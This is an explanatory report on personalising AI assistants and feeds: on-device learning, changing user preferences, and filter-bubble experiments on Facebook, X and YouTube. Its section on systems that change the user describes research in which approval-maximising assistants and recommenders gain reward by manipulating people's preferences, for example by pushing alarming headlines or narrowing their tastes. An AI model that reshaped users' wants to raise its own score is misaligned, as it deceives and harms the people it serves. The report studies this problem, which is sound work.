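Apple tuned about 30 speech recognition settings that determine how a phone builds a personal vocabulary from contacts, searches and other text. Combining the phone's transcript with the server's reduced the word error rate from 24.4 to 20.1 per cent on requests whose final transcript included words from the personal vocabulary. When the combination changed a transcript that contained only general vocabulary, the rate fell by 0.2 points, so most of the benefit came from the personal words and not from having a second recogniser. Requests with personal words made up about 3.9 per cent of the total, so if they were of average length, the overall error rate fell by less than 0.2 points, although someone whose contacts have unusual names would notice a much larger difference.

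The same design would suit triage. Apple's server received scores for a handful of settings, which reveal much less than an update with millions of numbers, and everything learned about the individual stayed on the phone. An inbox assistant could use this design to learn how far to move each user's threshold after a correction, while Ruth's corrections stayed on her phone.

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes more recent methods from Apple that learn only about the population of users. MacRumors covered them in April 2025 in *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence*. Apple does not train its main language models on users' private data. To find out which requests for custom emoji are popular, it checks whether a certain phrase has appeared on phones whose owners have opted in, and the phones sometimes send a random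 answer. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that hundreds of people must use a phrase before Apple can discover it.

Suppose Apple polls a million phones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a phrase at random. There will be about 10,000 false reports, and that number will typically vary by about 100. Apple could therefore detect a phrase that a few hundred people actually use, but not one that only Ruth uses.

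Apple adapted the method for email. A language model writes artificial messages, and Apple sends numerical representations of them to participating phones. Each phone finds the representation closest to a small sample of its owner's recent emails and reports the match with noise added. Apple learns which artificial messages resemble a lot of real mail and uses them to test and train features such as email summaries. This should improve summaries of common kinds of mail, but it cannot teach the model which of Ruth's emails matter to her.

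### Adapting a language model on a phone

Gboard's models are tiny compared with the language models that can summarise an inbox. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) presents software for fine-tuning language models on phones and identifies memory and energy as the main constraints. Geyko and colleagues measured memory and energy use on an iPhone 17 Pro while training adapters for a model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each.

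Memory was manageable. Training used at most 4.1 GB on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and the phone closed any app that used more than about 6 GB. An 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on texts of 512 tokens. Energy was a bigger problem. Geyko and colleagues trained on individual users' histories of product reviews, going through each history three times with the phone unplugged:

| Reviews in the history | Charge at start | Hours | Share of a full charge used | Outcome |
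|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 85% | 1.7 | 47% | Finished |
| 550 | 85% | 3.0 | 79% | Phone shut down just before the end |
| 550 | 100% | 3.1 | 80% | Finished |
| 987 | 100% | 3.6 | 93% | Phone shut down a little over halfway |

The phone heated up and lost half its speed within minutes, and pausing to let it cool made training take longer overall. The app had to stay open with the screen on because Apple's operating system blocked it from using the graphics processor in the background. Training used about 0.04 joules per token. At 500 tokens per email and three passes, one full charge would be enough to train on roughly 870 emails. Training while plugged in avoids draining the battery, but the phone is still unavailable for hours.

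Some of the time and energy that learning takes is due to software designed only to run models. Geyko and colleagues repaired a faulty routine in Apple's machine-learning software, which cut the time for the 405-review history from 2.6 hours to 1.7 and the energy by a third. Only one of ten other software packages had a fast version of the same routine.

The researchers trained adapters on the phone for 100 people who had tagged films, with a median history of 36 items. Training took a median of three minutes. Accuracy over all the test questions was 48.6 per cent, up from 36.6 per cent with a shared adapter that had learned the task from other people. On a server, adapters trained on somebody else's history gained only about a tenth as much as those trained on the user's own, so most of the improvement was specific to the user.

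The average gain per user was much smaller, at 2.7 points. Eight people with at least 100 items gained 17 points on average, and heavy users also supplied more of the test questions. Groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4 points. The researchers tested six other tasks only on a server, and there personal adapters made little difference and sometimes slightly worsened results.

Learning the task from other people helped more than learning about the individual, so a phone that starts with a good shared model has much less left to learn. In a separate film-tagging test, the original model scored 27.8 per cent with four of the user's past items in its prompt. With the shared adapter, it scored 46.8 per cent without any information about the user and 54.7 per cent with the four items.

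Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, avoid training on the phone. They call such training infeasible for the best models that phones can run, although Geyko and colleagues managed it with a 3-billion-parameter model. They instead use a hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another. It learns from thousands of users how a person's writing relates to the adapter that suits them. A new user's phone gives it eight examples, and it produces an adapter without further training.

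The researchers tested the idea on two models small enough for phones. With the smaller model, which has 1 billion parameters, and the larger of two adapter sizes, the overlap between generated product reviews and the users' real ones rose from 33.4 to 34.8 on the 100-point ROUGE-1 scale, with gains for 87 per cent of users. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same eight examples reached only 33.5, but it ran for only two training steps. When the hypernetwork received another user's examples, the score fell to 33.1, which is good evidence that it was using information about the individual.

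The gain is small, though, and the adapted model did worse on another measure. On Reddit posts, the same setup improved word overlap for 83 per cent of users, but for 95 per cent of them the adapted model gave their real text a lower probability than the shared model did. That would be a drawback in triage, where personal thresholds rely on good probabilities. Augenstein and colleagues also don't report timings or energy use on a phone.

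They acknowledge that the method relies on new users resembling the people in the training data, and they expect someone with very unusual habits to need real fine-tuning. Going by the film-tagging results, that person would probably also need a long history.

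## Studies of preferences that change over time

A system can learn more about an unusual user from a long history, but the older part may reflect preferences she no longer has. Suppose Ruth stops acting on supplier invoices in June. She may have handed the bills to a colleague, which is a lasting change of preference. It may be audit week, and her priorities will change back when it ends. Or the assistant may have ranked invoices low for so long that she has got used to paying late, in which case it has changed what she wants.

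A user's behaviour looks the same whether a change in her preferences is lasting, temporary, or caused by the system, but each case calls for a different response. After a lasting change, the system should drop the old preference. For a temporary switch, it should keep both preferences and learn when each applies. If the system caused the change, somebody has to decide whether it should serve the new preference.

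### How often preferences change

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In surveys about every two weeks, participants described something new they planned to do, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated these on a seven-point scale. They rated the same six again at the next survey. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5 per cent of the 470 events that went ahead. With a two-point threshold, the figure was 45.7 per cent.

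People's ratings also vary from day to day when nothing has changed, so some of this change is probably noise. The survey also recorded planned events that did not happen. Ratings after those could show how much change to expect without an event, but Li and colleagues left them out of the estimate. All but one of the participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training, so the estimate may not apply to other people.

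People's preferences may shift with circumstances more often than they undergo lasting change. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that stable differences between people account for about 27 per cent of the variation in the psychological states they express, and concludes that context matters two to three times as much. That ratio seems to attribute all of the remaining 73 per cent to context, though some of it may be measurement error.

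### The cost of forgetting

The simplest way to follow a changing preference is to let old evidence fade. Let y be 1 if Ruth marks a supplier's message as important and 0 if she marks it as unimportant. The system updates its estimate m of how often she wants such messages by

m ← (1 − α) × m + α × y

where α is the forgetting rate. After n new labels, the old estimate keeps a weight of only (1 − α)^n.

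Suppose Ruth used to want 80 per cent of these messages and now wants 20 per cent. On average, the estimate falls below 50 per cent after 7 labels if α is 0.1 and after 35 if α is 0.02. If she labels one message a week, this takes seven weeks in the first case and eight months in the second.

Fast forgetting also makes the estimate less stable. While Ruth's preference stays the same, the variance of the estimate settles at

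variance of one label × α / (2 − α)

The variance of the estimate is about five times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.02. In effect, the fast estimate (α = 0.1) averages 19 labels and the slow one (α = 0.02) averages 99. If Ruth steadily wants 60 per cent of a supplier's messages, the fast estimate will be below one half almost a fifth of the time, and the slow one about 2 per cent of the time. For a preference that drifts gradually, the best α is roughly the typical drift per label divided by the standard deviation of a label. The constant C in Gmail's update rule involves a similar trade-off.

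No value of α works well for a temporary change in preference. If Ruth labels five invoices during audit week, even the fast estimate falls only from 80 to about 55 per cent, so invoices stay near the top all week. When the audit ends, the estimate is too low.

In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) describe a system whose confidence in a remembered preference decays at a rate that depends on the kind of preference. The system multiplies its confidence by e^(−γt), where t is the number of days since the user last confirmed the preference. The rate γ is 0.01 for stable preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a context or project, and 0.5 for passing goals. After nine days without confirmation, the system keeps 91, 41 and 1 per cent of its confidence respectively. When the system learned the three rates from data instead, they moved towards a single value and it followed fewer real changes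 in users' preferences.

One study tested several kinds of memory on simulated conversations. A memory that favoured recent statements followed 86 per cent of genuine changes in preference, but it also accepted 41 per cent of remarks that did not signal a change, such as sarcasm and typing errors. A fixed summary followed 63 per cent of the changes and accepted 25 per cent of the other remarks. The study's own system, which could ask the user when it was unsure, followed 84 per cent of the changes and accepted 9 per cent of the other remarks. Training on conversations from the same generator as the test conversations probably helped it.

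Reducing confidence as time passes would work badly for Ruth's rule about audit week. If the audit comes once a year and nothing confirms the rule in between, less than 3 per cent of the original confidence would remain by the next audit, even at the decay rate for stable preferences. It would make more sense to reduce confidence only when an audit week passes and Ruth behaves differently.

### Assistants that miss a change

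Users often tell an assistant about an event in their lives without explaining how it affects their preferences. Li and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. One user likes Socratic discussion but starts to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive, and doesn't tell the assistant about the new preference. The model has to choose the most suitable of five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

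Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8 per cent correct. On a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences, the newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 28.5 per cent. Giving these two models only the relevant conversations did not help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Gemini's score from 58 to 69 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's from 27 to 49 per cent. The models had therefore often seen the evidence without drawing the right conclusion. But GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong with this sentence, so the questions must also be hard for other reasons.

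Searching the history made the results worse, because a conversation about a new job, for example, does not resemble a question about tone. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 per cent of questions, while a random selection of the same size included it for 22.1 per cent.

The researchers also argue that models tend to choose replies that match outdated preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker. Such replies made up 29.2 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 25 per cent if errors were spread evenly. Nearly all of the excess came from conversations written by o3, one of the three models that generated the data. The share was 38.2 per cent in o3's conversations, and 25.7 and 24.6 per cent in those written by the other two. The tested models were also only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

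An assistant that inferred a new preference from every event might do well on such questions and badly with real users. In the researchers' survey, fewer than one in five events were followed by a large change in preferences. For example, if Ruth mentions that her daughter is moving to another school, Ruth probably still wants to see the school notices.

When a user does state a change, a summary that the model keeps rewriting may record it better than a searchable store of notes. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows the food preferences of one simulated user over 20 tasks. The rewritten summary crossed out spicy food and pork when she no longer wanted them, and kept lasting requirements such as delivery within 30 minutes. The searchable store often contained the right information, but the search failed to retrieve it, and the store's average reward was 0.18 lower. The comparison covers only one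 user, chosen to illustrate the difference.

### Memories with no single answer

Sometimes a user's history doesn't settle what they want now. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases about 40 invented people. Each case contains 8 to 11 memories, most of them related to a conflict, plus six distracting memories from the same area of life. The user then makes an ordinary request that leaves out the fact needed to resolve the conflict.

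In one case about email triage, Paula, who owns restaurant franchises, misses a supplier's invoice and pays a late fee. She starts filtering her mail strictly so that anything involving money or a decision stands out. After a few calm weeks she feels in control and stops. Then she misses a deadline from the franchisor, pays another fee, filters strictly again, and stops once the problem is over. The third time, she almost misses a message about a bank loan. Throughout, nothing may filter out messages about her child's tuition and financial aid.

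Paula now asks for help so that urgent financial mail never gets buried. A system that forgets quickly would learn in each calm spell that she doesn't want filtering, and would switch it off before the next bill arrived. A system that kept strict filtering on permanently would ignore that she has abandoned it three times. Yang and colleagues think a good assistant would recognise the cycle, protect the messages about her child, and ask whether she would accept a light, permanent watch on financial mail.

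They gave five models the memories directly and had two other models judge the replies. The judges awarded up to four points each for noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information and staying faithful to the memories. The average totals out of 20 were:

| Why the memories conflict | Cases | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
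| The answer depends on an unstated context | 193 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Sources contradict each other | 227 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| The person keeps going back and forth, like Paula | 121 | 10.8 | 10.1 |

Models most often failed by describing the conflict without asking the question that would resolve it. All five models were weakest at asking for information. In the back-and-forth cases, replies averaged 3.5 points for faithfulness but only 0.7 for asking and between 0.7 and 1.0 for suitable confidence. Models recounted the history accurately and then recommended a fixed plan as if the person would stick to it.

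Full marks for asking are hard to earn because the reply must explain how different answers to its question would change the advice, and a busy user might not want to read that explanation. But a reply could earn one point with a question that missed the conflict altogether, so an average of 0.7 is poor.

Yang and colleagues also had memory systems extract the memories from conversations. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7 per cent of cases, Mem0 in 69.1 per cent, A-Mem in 47.0 per cent and MemOS in 46.2 per cent. An assistant whose memory holds only Paula's latest instruction cannot recognise the cycle.

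Questions also burden the user, especially in triage, where the user wants fewer interruptions. Hossain and colleagues studied the related problem of deciding whether a statement in memory came from the user. They proved that asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake without asking is higher than the chance of a misleading answer plus the burden of the question, measured relative to the harm of one mistake. If interrupting Paula is a tenth as bad as a mistake and 5 per cent of answers mislead, the assistant should ask whenever it would otherwise be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time.

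### When the system changes the user

Paula's preferences shift back and forth without her assistant influencing them. A system that learns from approval can also raise its score by making the user easier to please.

Suppose an assistant sends Tomas one digest a day for two days, and each digest contains either market analysis or alarming headlines. At first he values the analysis at 2 and the headlines at −1. After a day of alarming headlines, he worries about missing something and values further headlines at 6 and the analysis at 0. Sending the analysis twice gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4, while sending the headlines twice gives −1 + 6 = 5. Training that maximises his approval over both days therefore favours the headlines, which he did not want when he started.

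A system that looked only one day ahead would choose the analysis. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where showing someone conspiracy theories loses 100 points the first time and gains 100 each time after that, so the total is positive from the third step. They prove for a simple class of models that if changing the user leads to higher average approval in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing them.

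Planning over a short horizon isn't safe either. Clickbait gets a user's attention immediately but loses their trust later, and a system can account for that loss only if it plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, an earlier paper by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), simulated the problem. Its users started with similar tastes. If their tastes moved in certain directions, their choices became more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over time. A third also planned ahead, but part of its reward came from recommending items that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random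 items.

| What the recommender maximised | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement and the two other measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement did so by drawing users towards one narrow range of tastes, and its recommendations had no value by the users' original standards. Adding the other two measures prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. However, Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting tastes would increase engagement, and real users' tastes may be harder to shift. Their remedy also discourages changes that users would welcome, such as coming to enjoy a difficult subject.

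Some evidence suggests that AI systems change people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. Testing for lasting effects requires random assignment over weeks, because people who choose to use an assistant heavily may have been changing anyway. The same researchers designed a month-long experiment of this kind with OpenAI, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes one that ran for three weeks and included a group without AI.

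Preferences can also weaken with exposure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people liked an AI that sought a relationship with them, especially a moderate version, but that its appeal declined over a month of use. The researchers conclude that the short-term judgements typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour later. Ruth might likewise prefer a chatty morning summary in every comparison during the first week but find it irritating by the fourth.

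*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for changes across whole populations. In its simulations, models and users learn from each other, and the variety of ideas shrinks. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers found drops in conceptual variety that coincided with the release of new model versions, which they call partial support for the hypothesis. A new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for, so the timing alone does not show that the models narrowed anyone's thinking.

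### Which self to serve

If the assistant can change what Tomas approves of, its designers have to decide whose approval counts. The two digests get different totals depending on who judges them:

| Who judges | Analysis on both days | Headlines on both days |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas as he is on each day | 4 | 5 |
| Tomas as he was at the start | 4 | −2 |
| Tomas as he is at the end | 4 | 12 |

Judging by the earlier self gives the sensible answer here only because the assistant met Tomas before he got hooked on the headlines. If it had met him afterwards, it would work to keep him hooked, even if he later wanted to stop. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns. The earlier self can also be wrong about what getting its wish will be like. In an example they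 adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant turns a man into a poet because that is his greatest ambition, and he hates being one.

Judging by the user's later preferences gives the strongest incentive to change the user. By this standard, the headlines score 12 against 4, and 6 against 2 even over a single day. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary preference training resembles this standard, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement.

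Their own proposal is to allow only changes that every version of the user would accept. For each set of preferences θ that the user could come to have, the system's behaviour must be worth at least as much as doing nothing:

value_θ(system's behaviour) ≥ value_θ(doing nothing)

Among the behaviours that pass, the system should choose one for which no other passing behaviour is better for one version of the user and at least as good for the rest. Suppose leaving the mail unsorted is worth 0 to every version of Tomas. The headlines then fail because his earlier self values them at −2. The analysis passes because his earlier self values it at 4 and his changed self values it at 0.

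This rule can easily rule out every option. If the changed Tomas valued the analysis at −1 instead of 0, neither digest would pass and the assistant would have to leave his mail unsorted. The objection would come from a version of Tomas who would exist only if the assistant had already sent him the alarming headlines. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including the preferences a user would have developed without the system, and find that each either rewards some objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

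Their model also cannot directly represent what people want to become. Tomas might wish he enjoyed market analysis more, and Paula might want help keeping her filter on. An assistant could ask about such wishes before acting on a change it may have helped cause, but by then the user answering would already have changed. If Paula instead gives her instructions in advance, just after paying a late fee, the assistant has to decide what to do when she asks a month later to turn the filter off.

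## Field experiments on filter bubbles in personalised feeds

The recommender in Carroll's simulation drew its users towards a narrow range of tastes because that made their choices easier to predict. Many people suspect that social media feeds do the same, and researchers have tested this on real users. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees that happens when a system keeps selecting what fits their past behaviour. The usual worry is that personal ranking narrows what people see, compared with what they would see without it, and that this narrowing changes what they believe or how they feel about other people. Either claim could be true without the other. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filter bubbles from "rabbit holes", in which the recommendations become more extreme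 over time.

Most of the experiments concern American politics, where researchers can sort both people and posts by party. They often ask participants to rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) degrees, and call hostility towards the other party affective polarisation. They report many effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 past about four others.

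### Does personal ranking narrow the feed?

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's records of what American adults saw in mid-2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. But people befriend people like themselves, so these figures don't show how much Facebook's ranking contributed.

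In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of ranking by moving randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports how this changed Facebook feeds and gives results from a related experiment that removed reshared posts. In a third experiment, Nyhan and colleagues had Facebook rank like-minded sources lower.

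| Share of what users saw | Default feed | Chronological feed | No reshared posts | Like-minded sources ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Like-minded posts per opposing post | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Facebook's default feed contained more like-minded content than the chronological feed, as the filter-bubble claim predicts, but it also contained more opposing content. The ratio of like-minded to opposing content was almost the same in both feeds. The ranking mainly displaced sources in the political middle, which made the feed more partisan but hardly more one-sided.

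The ranking on X, formerly Twitter, fits the claim even less well. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, had several hundred users save the first 100 posts from both their algorithmic and their chronological feeds in 2023. For Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, so it showed them more of the other side. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. The algorithm therefore made both groups' feeds more conservative, although among posts by political activists it favoured each user's own side. The biggest loss of variety was in the type of source, as news organisations supplied 27 per cent of the posts in chronological feeds but only 11 per cent in algorithmic ones.

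An experiment on Facebook by the economist Ro'ee Levy, which invited people to subscribe to news outlets, provides better evidence of narrowing. According to the summary in *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024), people engaged with the new outlets, but Facebook's algorithm limited how many posts they saw from outlets on the opposing side. Whether ranking narrows a feed thus depends on the platform and what the researchers measure.

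### Does a narrower feed change beliefs or feelings?

The most direct test was Nyhan and colleagues' three-month experiment with 23,377 users, about half of whom saw a third less content from like-minded sources. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03.

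One possible reason is that feeds contained little political content to remove. Participants in the control group saw about 267 posts a day. If their feeds resembled the median user's, about 18 of these were political, and ten of those came from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third would remove only three or four posts a day. Users also partly offset the change, because they became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

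The chronological feed did not significantly change polarisation or political knowledge either, although people spent much less time on the two platforms. Iyer reports that participants spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube. Some therefore swapped one personalised feed for another, which could hide part of the effect of leaving the first.

Liu and colleagues instead made recommendations more one-sided. They built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments with about 2,500 people each, participants saw a first video and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted system offered three from the side of the video just shown and one from the other.

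The slanted system made conservatives choose a conservative video 12 percentage points more often, and liberals a liberal one 6 points more often. Random clicking would also produce a difference of about 12 points. Someone choosing at random from the slanted lists would pick the starting side 75 per cent of the time at the first choice, then 62.5, 56 and 53 per cent, for an average of 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the balanced lists. The percentage falls because one choice from the other side reverses the slant of the next list. A recommender that relied on months of history would not change sides so easily, so this was a weak version of a filter bubble.

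Viewers' opinions barely moved. Only two effects on policy attitudes held up after correction for multiple tests, and they were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first video did influence moderates, which suggests that the questionnaire was sensitive enough to detect persuasion. In a fourth experiment, some people saw increasingly extreme videos, again with little effect. However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes.

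The experiment on X did change political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active users to stay on a randomly assigned algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. The most likely explanation is that the feed leaned conservative, not that it narrowed around each user's existing views.

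Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. If its influence were fully reversible, opinions should have become 0.12 standard deviations more liberal, but they became 0.02 more conservative. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not unfollow these accounts. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. People who deliberately chose the chronological feed may also react differently from those who kept the default.

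The tone of political posts may affect feelings more than their one-sidedness. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to re-rank X feeds for 1,256 people. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent one week moving these posts down for some participants and inserting more of them for others.

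People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The posts added to their feeds matched their own political leaning, so this part of the experiment came close to testing a hostile filter bubble. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment.

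The amount of content removed helps explain why this result differs from the one from Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained politics. These participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, nearly 11 per cent of them hostile, so the extension removed about 15 hostile posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues' intervention removed only 1.2 posts a day that Facebook classed as uncivil. The two definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

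### Years of use, new users and whole platforms

How much a short trial can reveal about years of use depends on how quickly influence fades. Suppose a feed shifts an attitude by an amount a each week, and a share d of the accumulated shift fades each week. After n weeks, the total shift is

a × (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

If 20 per cent of the accumulated effect fades each week, a 12-week trial captures 93 per cent of the long-run effect. If 1 per cent fades, it captures only 11 per cent. The same applies in reverse to trials that remove an influence from established users. A trial that ruled out an effect above 0.12 standard deviations after 12 weeks would therefore rule out a long-run effect above 0.13 in the first case. In the second, it would rule out only long-run effects above 1.1, which would be enormous. The experiments did not measure how fast the effects fade.

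Established users have also already built their networks. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that an algorithm may have recommended many of the like-minded people a user follows, and that ranking their posts lower for a few weeks does not undo those recommendations. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects varied with how long people had been on Facebook, but they still call for experiments on new users. The people who switched the algorithm on in the X experiment are the nearest substitute, but the algorithmic feed was the default, so most of them had probably seen it before choosing the chronological one.

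A trial on a few thousand people leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, politicians, journalists and other people who depend on attention might start to write differently. The experiments cannot measure that response, which could be larger than the effect on individual readers.

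Results can also depend on when an experiment is run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, a 2026 paper, simulated a switch from X's algorithm to a chronological feed. The chronological feed increased engagement in only about a third of the months. This is only a simulation, but it is a reason not to generalise from an experiment run during a single summer or election campaign.

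### What people click and what they say they want

Feeds usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will reply, share or linger. Engagement, like opens in Gmail, is a flawed signal and can differ from what users say they want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured this gap for 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

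The engagement-based feed contained more hostility towards the other political side than the chronological feed (by 0.24 standard deviations), and its political tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75). After reading its tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. They slightly preferred its tweets overall (by 0.06), but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a particularly poor guide to which political tweets people wanted to see. These results measure reactions to individual tweets, so they do not establish a lasting change in attitudes.

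Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. But the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered preferences can thus also produce a filter bubble, which is harder to object to because it reflects what they said they wanted.

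Other research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the reverse for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from the user's own group. People may be more willing to defend preferring their own party than preferring their own race.

The Twitter result also depends on how ties are broken. With only three possible scores for about twenty tweets, many tweets tied, and the researchers ordered these at random. When they instead favoured the less hostile tweet, the feed contained much less hostility towards the other side and no extra content from the user's own side. The scores came from people who had already read the tweets. A working system would have to predict the scores with little explicit feedback, since few users answer surveys or press buttons such as "Do not recommend".

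### Turning off profiling, user controls and added variety

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed is one such version, so the experiments give some idea of what users can expect if they opt out of profiling.

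Switching to a chronological feed changes what users see but does not necessarily improve it. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content by almost half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. On X, it restored many of the posts from news organisations, but seven weeks without the algorithm did not measurably change users' political views. The law also guarantees only the option to switch, and defaults strongly influence which feed people use. When X offered both feeds in 2023, 76 per cent of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the algorithmic one. The right is valuable to people who want control over their feeds, but the evidence does not support the idea that it cures polarisation.

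User controls can go further by letting people choose what to add to their feeds. In Levy's experiment, subscribing to news from the opposing side reduced people's hostility towards that side by about one degree on the 100-degree scale, although the political slant of the news did not measurably change their opinions. Such controls do little good if the feed's ranking can override them, and the effect might have been larger if Facebook's ranking had shown people more of the posts they had subscribed to.

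A platform can also add variety without asking users to choose it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used a browser extension that gave each of them either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees, and lowered the main index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations.

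Two of the five alternatives had statistically significant effects individually. One moved compassionate or thoughtful posts up and insulting or outraged ones down. The other added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests, until they made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed. This second alternative had an effect on polarisation of 0.044 standard deviations. Its design shows that a system can personalise the topics of the posts it adds while widening the range of sources.

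People whose feeds included added news reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.07 standard deviations) and did not become better informed. Across the five alternative rankings, daily use fell by 0.4 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.3 on X, so healthier rankings need not drive users away.

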